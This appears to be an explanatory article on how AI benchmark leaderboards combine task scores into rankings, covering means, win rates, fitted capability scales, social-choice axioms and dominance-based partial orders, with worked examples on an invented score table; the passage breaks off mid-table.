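# Testing whether AI benchmark rankings survive a change of aggregate score

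## Why a leaderboard's order depends on its formula

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, customers and researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. Because each benchmark covers a narrow skill, such as coding, mathematics or reading comprehension, they usually want results from several. A leaderboard collects these results, combines each model's scores into one number, and publishes a ranking based on that number. There is more than one sensible formula for combining the scores, and two formulas can put the same models in different orders using the same scores.

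A benchmark's score table has one row per model and one column per task, with higher numbers being better. An aggregate score is a function f(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) that turns a model's scores on m tasks into one number, and sorting the models by that number from highest to lowest gives the ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of social choice, the theory of how individual votes combine into a collective decision. Tasks are the voters, models are the candidates, and a "benchmark operator" takes the whole table and returns a ranking. This definition is slightly broader than a formula on one row, because a model's place can also depend on the other models' rows. It does under mean win rates and fitted ability scales, both in use in 2026.

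### How current leaderboards combine tasks

The simplest formula is the plain mean. HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports mean scores on some of its boards. *HELM Arabic* (2025) averages scores on seven Arabic-language benchmarks, and the HELM Long Context board averages scores on five tasks that involve very long documents. On the long-context board, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.88, 0.70, 0.97, 0.174 and 0.214, which average to the published 0.588.

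When tasks are weighted equally, those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. The eleven models range from 0.35 to 0.70 on one of the long-context question-answering tasks, but only from 0.110 to 0.176 on book summarisation. Moving from the lowest score to the highest therefore adds 0.07 to a model's mean on the question-answering task, but about 0.013 on summarisation. The models in second, third and fourth place are 0.005 apart, so this arbitrary difference in scale is large enough to decide their order.

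A weighted mean makes some of these choices explicit. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which covers nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category carries 25% of the index, but the evaluations within it carry between 5% and 15% each. One of them, a test of long office projects called AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating (a number estimated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points thus becomes 0.05, which at a 15% weight adds 0.75 points on a 100-point index. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The divisor therefore acts as a second weight that is not listed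 in the column of weights. The formula also changes over time, and Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1 as recently as August 2026.

Other leaderboards discard the size of the differences by using a mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. MedHELM, a leaderboard for clinical tasks that CRFM helped to create, has a column for mean win rate. In February 2026, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked which organisation would lead MedHELM in May, and said it would use that column to decide the answer (*Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, 2026). Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the HELM leaderboards have stayed online since 1 June 2026 but receive no new evaluations, so MedHELM's order may now be close to final.

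Gordienko and colleagues call this kind of rule ordinal because it uses only which model beat which on each task. They call a rule such as the mean cardinal because it uses the sizes of the scores. They also point out that when no two models tie on a task, the mean win rate produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival placed below it on each ballot. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the Borda count.

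The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, replaces averaging with a statistical model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that every AI model has a single capability C, that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one far above it should score close to 100%. The slope α sets how steeply the curve rises. A least-squares fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a mild penalty on large parameter values. Because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, Ho and colleagues fix the WinoGrande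 benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The ranking sorts the models by estimated capability, C.

The fit is needed because most real score tables are incomplete. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the cells. A plain mean of each model's available scores would favour models tested on easy benchmarks. The fit instead estimates difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks, which is how the Epoch AI index combines 41 of them. The fit also determines how much each benchmark counts. Where a model is on the flat part of a benchmark's curve, a large change in C barely alters the predicted score, so that benchmark has little effect on the estimate. All the values are estimated jointly, so a model's value may shift when new models or results are added, even if its own scores have not changed, as Epoch AI warns.

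Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot really capture what a model can do, and their own results show this. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark with images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. If models are strong in different areas, a ranking by overall capability has to weigh those strengths against each other, and how it does so depends on the formula.

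A fitted scale can still rank models in the same order as a mean. The Rasch model is similar to Epoch's but simpler, because all questions share one slope. It gives the same ability to any two models that answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test. Consistent with this, Stanford CRFM found identical rankings by Rasch ability and by average score on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The two rankings can differ when questions have different slopes or models take different tests.

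Most readers of a leaderboard never learn that someone chose the formula behind its order. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) object less to the mean itself than to using it by default without saying so. On one HELM board, they found that ranking models by their weakest task instead of their mean score replaced the entire top five.

### One table, three rankings

A small invented table makes the mechanism easy to follow. The five models do not exist; the scores are percentages.

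| Model | Coding | Maths | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 97 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 66 | 96 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 65 | 98 |
| D | 75 | 35 | 74 | 95 |
| E | 30 | 38 | 45 | 94 |

Three standard averages combine the four scores in different ways. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄.

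| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.75 | 75.56 | 74.40 |
| B | 76.00 | 75.17 | 74.43 |
| C | 68.25 | 66.12 | 64.25 |
| D | 69.75 | 65.54 | 60.66 |
| E | 51.75 | 46.86 | 43.24 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the models in the order A, B, D, C, E. The geometric mean gives A, B, C, D, E, and the harmonic mean gives B, A, C, D, E.

The three means differ in how much an extra point on a weak task adds to the aggregate score. Under the arithmetic mean, a point adds the same amount on every task. Under the geometric mean, the amount is proportional to 1/x, where x is the task score, so a point gained at 35 counts twice as much as one gained at 70. Under the harmonic mean, the amount is proportional to 1/x², so the point gained at 35 counts four times as much. Model D scores 35 in maths. Under the arithmetic mean, its good coding and science scores make up for that,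 and D finishes 1.5 points ahead of C. D finishes 0.6 points behind C under the geometric mean and 3.6 points behind under the harmonic mean. A and B change places for the same reason, since B's lowest score is 66 and A's is 60, but the harmonic mean separates them by only 0.03 points.

A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. Each model has 16 chances to win, against four rivals on each of four tasks. A wins 13 of them, B 10, C 8, D 8 and E 1, so C and D tie. Half of C's wins come from reading, where all five models score within four points of each other. If E, the weakest model, is removed, C loses four wins because it had beaten E on every task, while D loses only three because E had beaten it in maths. D then moves ahead of C, 5 wins to 4, though neither model's scores have changed. For a fixed list of models, the mean win rate is an ordinary formula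 applied to a model's row of scores, but changing the list changes the formula.

### Counting the disagreements

The Kendall tau distance measures how far apart two rankings are by counting the pairs of models that appear in opposite order. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) uses this count to compare rankings of AI agents, as well as a normalised version that divides it by the total number of pairs. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five models give ten pairs.

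Kendall tau, written τ, turns the distance into a measure of agreement between two rankings without ties:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Identical rankings have τ = 1 and exactly reversed rankings have τ = −1. A value of 0 means the rankings disagree on half of the pairs.

The arithmetic and geometric rankings differ only in the order of C and D. That is one pair in ten, so their distance is 1 and τ = 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The arithmetic and harmonic rankings differ in the order of both C and D and A and B, so their distance is 2 and τ = 0.6. Because τ counts every pair equally, each swap lowers it by 0.2, even though someone who wants only the best model would care a great deal about the swap of A and B and hardly at all about the swap of C and D.

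### Orders that leave some pairs open

When formulas rank a pair of models differently, one reasonable response is to leave that pair unranked. A ranking that allows this is called a partial order. It must still place X above Z if X is above Y and Y is above Z, and it cannot place any model above itself.

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the table, A and B both dominate E because they beat it on all four tasks. A scores higher than B on coding, science and reading, but B scores higher on maths, so neither dominates the other and the pair is incomparable.

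Three models have six possible complete rankings. Two of them, (A, B, E) and (B, A, E), keep both A and B above E, as the partial order does. A complete ranking that agrees with a partial order on every pair it orders is called a linear extension. The other four rankings contradict the partial order by putting E above A, B or both. A partial order therefore describes a set of complete rankings, which can differ only in how they order the incomparable pairs.

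### From a few formulas to all the admissible ones

Trying a few formulas gives only an upper limit on how many pairs all formulas would order the same way, because each added formula can remove pairs from the agreed list but can't add any. In the invented table, the three averages agree on eight of the ten pairs, including A above D and B above D. But a weighted mean with 90% of the weight on science and the rest split equally gives D 73.4 and A 70.9 and puts D first, which reverses both of those pairs.

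Alternatively, the analyst can consider every reasonable formula at once. The analyst first lists axioms that a reasonable formula must satisfy, and calls an aggregate score admissible if it satisfies all of them. Without axioms, the set would include a formula that rewards low scores, and no pair of models would keep the same order under every formula. A pair is comparable if all admissible scores order it the same way, and incomparable otherwise. In choosing the axioms, the analyst decides explicitly whether to admit a formula with 90% of its weight on science, whereas an analyst who tries only three averages makes that decision without noticing.

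To test a leaderboard this way, an analyst first states the axioms that an admissible score must satisfy, then finds the pairs of models that every admissible score orders the same way. These pairs form a partial order, and their number divided by the number of all pairs is the comparable share, p. Any two admissible rankings have a Kendall tau of at least 2p − 1. If this bound is too weak to be useful, the analyst repeats the steps with a smaller range of task weights. Before reporting the result or using it to choose a model, the analyst checks how much it depends on sampling error, on tasks where every model scores near the ceiling, and on tasks that measure nearly the same thing. The steps come from order theory, social choice, AI evaluation and the study of composite indices (single figures that combine several statistics, such as a national development index), and no published study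 appears to apply all of them to an AI leaderboard.

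## Choosing the axioms an aggregate score must satisfy

Most of the axioms below come from welfare economics, where economists combine the well-being of many people into one figure. Here tasks take the place of people. In the formal statements, x and y are the rows of models X and Y, and f is the aggregate score.

### Monotonicity and symmetry

If X dominates Y, weak monotonicity requires f(x) ≥ f(y), and strict monotonicity requires f(x) > f(y). A model that does better on one task and no worse on the rest should not rank lower. Ranking models by their weakest task satisfies only the weak form. Model D in the invented table could raise its coding score from 75 to 90, and its minimum would still be 35. The geometric mean satisfies the strict form only while every score is positive, because a single zero makes the product zero. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric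 Machine Learning*, limits strict monotonicity to rows without zeros for this reason.

Monotonicity is wrong for a quantity whose best value lies in the middle, such as the share of requests a model refuses. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) lists "direction", meaning whether a large value is good, among the first properties to check. The analyst can reverse the sign of cost or response time, but has to replace a refusal rate with something like the share of requests the model handled correctly.

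Symmetry between tasks means that f(x) stays the same when the scores in a row change places. If A had scored 60 in coding and 80 in maths, instead of the reverse, its aggregate score would be the same. Symmetry suits an analyst who knows nothing about how readers will use the models, and so has no reason to favour one task. It excludes both the formula with 90% of its weight on science and the Artificial Analysis index, with its weights of 5% to 15%.

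Symmetry is the wrong axiom for a company that will use a model only to write code. It also fails when tasks overlap, because a skill tested twice counts twice. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes axioms for weights that correct for this. Cousins uses a weaker version of symmetry in which the weights are reordered together with the scores, so it requires only that the names of the components make no difference.

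### Preference for balance

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle comes from the study of income inequality. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) states it for a transfer of δ units from a higher value xⱼ to a lower value xᵢ, where 0 < δ < (xⱼ − xᵢ)/2. The limit on δ keeps the lower value below the higher one. The strict form requires f to rise after every such transfer, and the weak form requires only that f not fall. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) adopts the weak form because a plain sum would fail the strict one.

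Suppose model D lost 10 points in coding and gained 10 in maths, making its scores 65, 45, 74 and 95. Its arithmetic mean would stay at 69.75, while its geometric mean would rise from 65.54 to 67.34. An aggregate equal to a model's highest task score would fail even the weak form, because transferring points away from the best task lowers it.

Rewarding balance makes sense for a general assistant, because people will bring it all sorts of requests, including ones it handles badly. It makes much less sense for a developer who sends each request to whichever model is best at that kind of work. That developer would send science requests to D, which has the highest science score in the table.

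### Separability and continuity

Suppose two models have identical scores on some tasks. Separability means that changing those scores in the same way for both models never changes which model ranks higher. A reader can then compare the two models using only the tasks on which their scores differ.

The median fails this axiom. Suppose model X scores 40 and 80 on two tasks, model Y scores 55 and 60, and both score 30 on a third. The medians are 40 and 55, so Y ranks higher. If both instead score 90 on the third task, the medians are 80 and 60, and X ranks higher.

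Such a reversal is sometimes correct. Separability is the wrong axiom when one skill determines how useful another is. For example, if two models can both operate software tools reliably, the better programmer may be more useful, but if neither can, their programming skill is of little use and the better writer may be the better choice.

Continuity means that if X ranks above Y, X stays above Y after any small enough change in the scores. Formally, the rows that rank at least as high as a given row form a closed set, and so do those that rank at most as high. The axiom excludes leximin, a rule that compares the models' worst scores, then their second-worst scores if the worst ones tie, and so on. Suppose X scores 50, 90, 90 and 90, and Y scores 50.1, 51, 51 and 51. Leximin ranks Y first as long as Y's worst score is above 50, but ranks X first if that score falls to exactly 50.

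Benchmark scores are estimates from a limited number of questions, so a jump of this kind is hard to defend. But a hospital that accepts only models with at least 95% on a safety test wants a jump at 95%, and should apply that requirement before any averaging. A continuous score can still rank close pairs unstably. The harmonic mean is continuous, but it separates A and B by only 0.03 points, so a tiny change in either row could reverse their order.

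### Rescaling a task and adding a model

Invariance to rescaling means that the ranking stays the same when the analyst multiplies every model's score on task j by a positive number λⱼ, which may differ between tasks. The arithmetic mean does not satisfy this axiom. If the invented maths test were marked out of 200 instead of 100, A's mean would become 91.75 and B's 94.00, so B would overtake A. The geometric mean satisfies it, because doubling the scores on one task multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same fourth root of 2. The arithmetic mean does satisfy a weaker axiom, invariance to a common scale, which requires the ranking to stay the same only when the multiplier is the same for all tasks.

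The stronger axiom suits tasks with unrelated units, such as an Elo rating and a percentage. It is wrong when the units match, because it discards that information. It also makes a rise from 1% to 2% count as much as a rise from 50% to 100%.

Independence from other models means that the order of X and Y depends only on their own rows. A fixed formula f(x) satisfies this, but the mean win rate does not, because removing model E from the invented table broke the tie between C and D.

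The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For world history, they ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, speed and answer length, and Claude 3 Opus placed above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, reversed their order. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

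Independence has a drawback when some scores are missing. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how hard a benchmark is from other models' results, which a strictly independent rule could not use.

### How the axioms narrow the choice

Very many formulas satisfy monotonicity, including every weighted mean, the median and the minimum. Symmetry rules out weighted means with unequal weights. Separability rules out the median and the minimum. The minimum fails because two models with the same lowest score on the same benchmark are tied, but may stop being tied if that shared score rises. Continuity rules out leximin.

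With three or more tasks, strict monotonicity, separability and continuity leave only formulas that rank models by a sum g₁(x₁) + … + gₘ(xₘ), where each g is an increasing function. The result goes back to the economist William Gorman in 1968. Symmetry makes all the g's the same. If the ranking must also survive a common change of scale, Cousins shows that g has to be a power or a logarithm. Every remaining formula then ranks models in the same order as some power mean:

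Mₚ(x) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₘᵖ)/m)^(1/p), with M₀ equal to the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean is p = 1 and the harmonic mean is p = −1, so the three averages applied earlier to the invented table all belong to this family. As p falls towards minus infinity, Mₚ approaches the minimum. Weak preference for balance requires p ≤ 1, and the strict form requires p < 1. Cousins combines results for groups of people rather than benchmark tasks, but the mathematics is the same.

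Replacing the common scale with a separate scale for each task leaves only p = 0. Sprumont (2018), in *Ranking by rating*, proves a closely related theorem, and its exact wording is important because two of its terms differ from those used here. Sprumont's "separability" is independence from other models, and "symmetry" means that two models that exchange rows also exchange places. The theorem assumes at least three models and strictly positive scores. A ranking method is then separable and symmetric in these senses, strictly monotonic, continuous and invariant to rescaling each task if and only if it ranks models by

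x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × xₘ^βₘ,

where the weights β are positive and add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean. The weights are equal only if the analyst also requires symmetry between tasks.

Multiplying a task's scores by λ adds log λ to every model's log score on that task. If such additions never change the order of the models, the order of any two can depend only on the differences between their log scores on each task. If the order is also continuous and monotonic, it must rank models by a weighted sum of their log scores, which is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted geometric mean.

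The same argument can be made with raw scores instead of logarithms. Suppose the ranking must stay the same when a constant is added to every model's score on a task, where the constant can differ between tasks. The ranking can then depend only on differences between raw scores, and the formula has to be a weighted arithmetic mean. No formula has both kinds of invariance. For example, if two models with different scores on a task tie under a geometric mean, adding 10 points to both scores on that task breaks the tie.

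Sprumont gives another incompatible set of conditions, for methods that assign each model a numerical grade as well as a rank. If the grades must respond consistently to rescaling tasks and rescaling models, a method cannot both satisfy independence from other models and tie all models whenever every task has the same total and every model has the same total. Sprumont would drop the tie condition, and argues that a model scoring 3/9 on each of three tasks should rank above one scoring 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, as it does under the geometric mean.

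### The older dispute in computer benchmarking

Computer engineers argued over the same choice in the 1980s. They timed several programs on each machine and often divided each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. When they took the arithmetic mean of these ratios, the winner could depend on which machine was the reference. In 1986 Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which satisfies the rescaling axiom and so gives the same ranking whichever machine is the reference.

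Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith assumed that the faster computer is the one that finishes the work in less total time. In Smith's example below, each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations, and the three means are in millions of operations per second.

| Computer | Program 1 (s) | Program 2 (s) | Total (s) | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
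|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 50.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean of the speeds puts Computer 1 first by a factor of nine, although Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish. The geometric mean puts Computer 3 first but ties the other two. Only the harmonic mean ranks all three by total time, because it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one processor was the slowest by weighted average time and the fastest by geometric mean.

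The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, still adopted a weighted geometric mean for its graphics benchmark in May 1995, as Licea-Kane recounts in *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf Composite Numbers*. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, explains that the choice of reference machine does not affect the geometric mean, but that the geometric mean does not predict running time.

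Smith's argument is decisive when there is a total the user cares about. Running times in seconds add up to the user's total wait, so a ranking that ignores their sum leaves out how long the user waits. For AI benchmarks, the nearest equivalent is the number of jobs a model will complete from a known mix of work. If 60% of the jobs are coding and 40% are maths, the expected share completed is 0.6 times the coding score plus 0.4 times the maths score. Smith's reasoning therefore leads to a weighted arithmetic mean, not a harmonic one, because success rates already count successes per attempt. Without a known mix of work, there is no such total, and the case for the geometric mean is stronger.

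### Arrow's theorem and a way around it

Some analysts distrust the sizes of benchmark scores and want to use only the order of the models on each task. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 limits what they can achieve. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it with tasks as voters. When there are at least three models, no rule that turns every possible set of task rankings into one complete ranking can meet all of these conditions:

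- If every task ranks X above Y, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task always decides the final order.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that the independence condition rules out any use of the size of a lead, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 1,000. It adds that this may be acceptable when tasks differ in scale or difficulty, because the sizes of leads may then not be comparable across tasks.

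The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses the sizes, or to a partial order. Dominance is a partial order that meets all three conditions and avoids the contradiction by leaving some pairs of models unordered.

*Beyond Arrow* instead questions the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues compare each pair of models within each MMLU subject on metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length, and prefer the model that wins on a majority of them. This can produce a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

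They then identify three patterns in the rankings that make cycles impossible. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, on the subject of human aging, the models can be placed in the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. Accuracy ranks the first model highest, answer length the middle one and speed the last, and GPT-4-0613 beats both of the others by majority. Rankings are group-separable if every subset of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. They are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. When any of these patterns holds, majority voting gives a complete ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, although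 the proofs for single-peaked and group-separable rankings require an odd number of metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models, most with three to five members, against 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness was the most common, at 40.9%. Majority voting produced no contradiction in 93.65% of individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

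These averages combine very different results for different kinds of metric. When all the metrics measured accuracy, single-peakedness held on every subject in 411 of 415 combinations. This is unsurprising because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. When the set included at least one efficiency metric, single-peakedness held on every subject in only 33.1% of combinations. On another collection, OpenML, only four of 80 datasets showed any of the patterns, although 40 gave a consistent ranking.

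The result can therefore be used to check a particular table, but it gives no general assurance about leaderboards. Larger sets of models were less likely to show the patterns, and public leaderboards often list dozens of models. The main test also treated metrics within a subject as voters, so it does not show how often rankings from different tasks, such as coding and reading, would fit the patterns.

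### Axioms for the score on a single task

Each number in a score table is itself the result of a formula, and that formula may fail reasonable axioms before any averaging across tasks begins. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, treat a system's performance as a probability distribution over outcomes. For a classifier that answers yes or no, the outcomes are true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The user assigns each outcome a satisfaction S, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Piérard and colleagues propose three axioms:

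1. The ranking follows from an order on performances, so adding or removing a system never changes the relative order of the others.
2. If one system's satisfaction is certain to be at most some value s, and another's is certain to be at least s, the first cannot rank as better.
3. Combining systems in permitted ways, such as choosing one at random for each input, cannot produce a system sure to rank above the best of them or below the worst.

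They then give a family of "ranking scores" that satisfy all three when the permitted combinations are random choices. The user also assigns each outcome an importance I, which is zero or positive, and the score is

R = E[I × S] / E[I],

where E is the average over outcomes. With equal importance for all four outcomes, R is accuracy. If only true and false positives have importance, R is precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. The F₁ score results from giving true positives an importance of 1, both kinds of error 1/2, and true negatives 0.

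Among popular scores, balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa satisfy the axioms only if the share of positive cases is fixed. The Matthews correlation coefficient, markedness, the odds ratio, and the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates fail even then.

The last of these is easy to check. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so its geometric mean is 0. One that always answers "no" also gets 0. Choosing between their answers by coin toss gives rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and a geometric mean of 0.5. Choosing randomly between two useless classifiers therefore raises the score, which violates the third axiom.

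A score can fail an axiom without changing many rankings. When half the cases were positive, Piérard and colleagues found a Kendall tau of 0.963 between the orderings produced by the Matthews coefficient and the closest ranking score. With no restriction on the share of positives, the highest tau was 0.746.

Other axioms lead to other scores. A measure has a constant baseline if random guessing earns the same expected score however often it guesses "yes". Accuracy doesn't, because if 90% of cases are negative, always guessing "no" earns 90%, while a coin toss earns an expected 50%. The Matthews coefficient has a constant baseline of zero. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) proves that no measure for two-class problems can combine an exact constant baseline with monotonicity and a "distance" property, which lets users read the measure as a distance between two labellings.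 The paper's preferred compromise is a measure with monotonicity, the distance property and an approximately constant baseline.

The third axiom also conflicts with strict preference for balance when an analyst applies it to a row of task scores. If one model scores 90 in coding and 10 in maths, and another scores the reverse, symmetry makes them tie. Choosing between them at random for each request gives an average of 50 on both tasks, and strict preference for balance ranks this mixture above either model. An analyst therefore has to give up one of the three conditions. The arithmetic mean gives up strict preference for balance and meets only the weak form.

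### When 70% on one task equals 70% on another

Gordienko and colleagues observe in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that many benchmark suites still default to the arithmetic mean, despite the criticism that improvements on different tasks may not be comparable. How comparable the tasks must be depends on the formula. An arithmetic mean requires one point to be worth the same on every task, but the tasks can have different zeros, because adding a constant to every model's score on a task doesn't change the ranking. A geometric mean requires a meaningful zero on each task, but the units can differ. The minimum requires the scores themselves to be comparable across tasks, because it depends on whether 60 in maths is worse than 66 in science.

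Chance is the easiest difference to correct. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing correctly. Its expected score is x = k + (1 − k)c, and therefore

k = (x − c) / (1 − c).

After correction for guessing, a score of 70% becomes 40% on a yes-or-no test and 60% on a test with four options, and stays at 70% where guessing never succeeds. If errors in the answer key limit even a perfect model to a score u, the analyst can divide by u − c instead of 1 − c, where c is the score expected from guessing.

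This correction can change which model ranks first. Suppose the maths test in the invented table has four options per question. A's maths score falls from 60 to 46.7 and B's from 72 to 62.7. Their arithmetic means become 73.42 and 73.67, so B overtakes A. The order changed because dividing by 0.75 increased the weight of maths by a third; subtracting the chance level had no effect on it. With a geometric mean, only the subtraction can change the order, and the formula fails if a model scores below chance, because the corrected score is negative.

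The ranking can also depend on whether the score counts successes or errors. If X scores 50% and 99% on two tasks and Y scores 60% and 90%, the geometric mean of the success rates puts Y ahead, 73.5 to 70.4. But the geometric mean of the error rates (50% and 1% for X, 40% and 10% for Y), where lower is better, puts X far ahead, 7.1 to 20. Cousins shows that a formula for combining errors prefers balance only if p is at least 1, so a geometric mean of error rates rewards unevenness. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking whether it is applied to successes or errors.

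Correcting scores for chance does not remove differences in difficulty between tasks. As Zhang and Hardt note, even when two tasks have similar scales, gains may be easier to make on one than on the other, and the mean then rewards work on the easier task. Whether ten more points in maths are worth ten more in coding depends on what someone wants to do with the model. If the analyst knows what mix of work the model will do, that mix determines the exchange rate between tasks. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume an exchange rate, and can let it vary across the admissible scores.

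### Matching axioms to purposes

Adding an axiom rules out some formulas, so more pairs of models become comparable, but the result will convince only readers who accept the axiom. Each set of axioms below also has its own test for whether a pair is comparable.

| Purpose | Axioms | Formulas that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Serve readers whose needs are unknown and may differ widely | Monotonicity | Every weighted mean, and many others |
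| Compare general assistants on tasks with comparable scales | Monotonicity, symmetry, continuity, weak preference for balance | A broad family that includes the minimum and power means with p ≤ 1 |
| Predict successes on a known mix of work | Strict monotonicity, continuity, independence from other models, invariance to adding a constant to a task | Weighted arithmetic means, with weights taken from the mix |
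| Combine tasks that have true zeros but unrelated units | Strict monotonicity, continuity, independence from other models, invariance to rescaling each task | Weighted geometric means |
| Use only the order of the models on each task | Arrow's conditions | None that works for every table; majority voting where the rankings fit a suitable pattern |

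## Turning the axioms into a partial order of models

Most sets of axioms admit infinitely many formulas, so an analyst cannot find the comparable pairs by trying every formula. For three common sets (monotonicity alone, monotonicity with symmetry, and those two with preference for balance), a short calculation on two models' rows shows whether the models are comparable. Ogryczak (2002), in *Multiple criteria optimization and decisions under risk*, gives a test for each set, applied to choosing between investments whose returns depend on which of several scenarios occurs. The mathematics is the same when tasks replace scenarios.

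A correct test must meet two conditions. If X passes the test against Y, every admissible score must rank X above Y. If neither model passes against the other, at least one admissible score must rank X higher and another must rank Y higher. Otherwise, the test would fail to rank a pair that every admissible score orders the same way. Under the weak form of the axioms, some admissible scores may tie the two models, so a pair counts as comparable if no admissible score reverses its order.

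### Monotonicity alone: dominance

Under monotonicity alone, X ranks above Y exactly when X dominates Y. If X dominates Y, the ranking follows directly from the axiom. If neither dominates the other and their rows differ, each model leads on at least one task. A weighted mean can then put either model first if nearly all its weight is on a task where that model leads. Both weightings give monotonic scores, so the pair is incomparable.

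Such weights can be extreme. In the invented table, A leads C by 20 points in coding, 10 in maths and 5 in science, while C leads by 1 point in reading. If the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally, C overtakes A only when reading has more than 92% of the weight. Monotonicity does not exclude such a weighting, so A and C remain unordered.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove a version of this result for weighted means. Their Theorem 1 starts from an index that ranks X strictly above Y under some initial weights. No other set of weights reverses that order, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, if and only if

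x₁ ≥ y₁, x₂ ≥ y₂, …, xₘ ≥ yₘ.

If the inequalities hold, multiplying each by its weight and adding them up shows that X's weighted mean is at least as high as Y's. Conversely, suppose that no weights put Y ahead. When a single task has all the weight, the weighted mean is the score on that task, so X scores at least as high as Y on it. Repeating this for each task gives all m inequalities.

The theorem shows that weighted means, a small subset of the monotonic formulas, already produce every possible disagreement. An analyst who allows only weighted means, with no limit on the weights, finds the same comparable pairs as one who also allows medians and minimums. The same holds for weighted geometric means of positive scores, because taking logarithms turns them into weighted means without changing which model leads on any task.

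Foster and colleagues applied the test to the Human Development Index, then an equally weighted mean of health, education and income scores. Dominance decided 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries, or 69.8%, but only four of the 45 pairs among the top ten. Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada, each by about 0.006. Australia was ahead on all three components, so no weights could reverse its lead. Ireland was ahead on only two, and moving five percentage points of weight from each of education and income to health put Canada ahead. The size of a lead therefore does not show whether it depends on the weights.

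### Adding symmetry: sorted scores

With symmetry added, the test is to sort each model's scores from worst to best and then check for dominance between the sorted rows.

| Model | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 97 |
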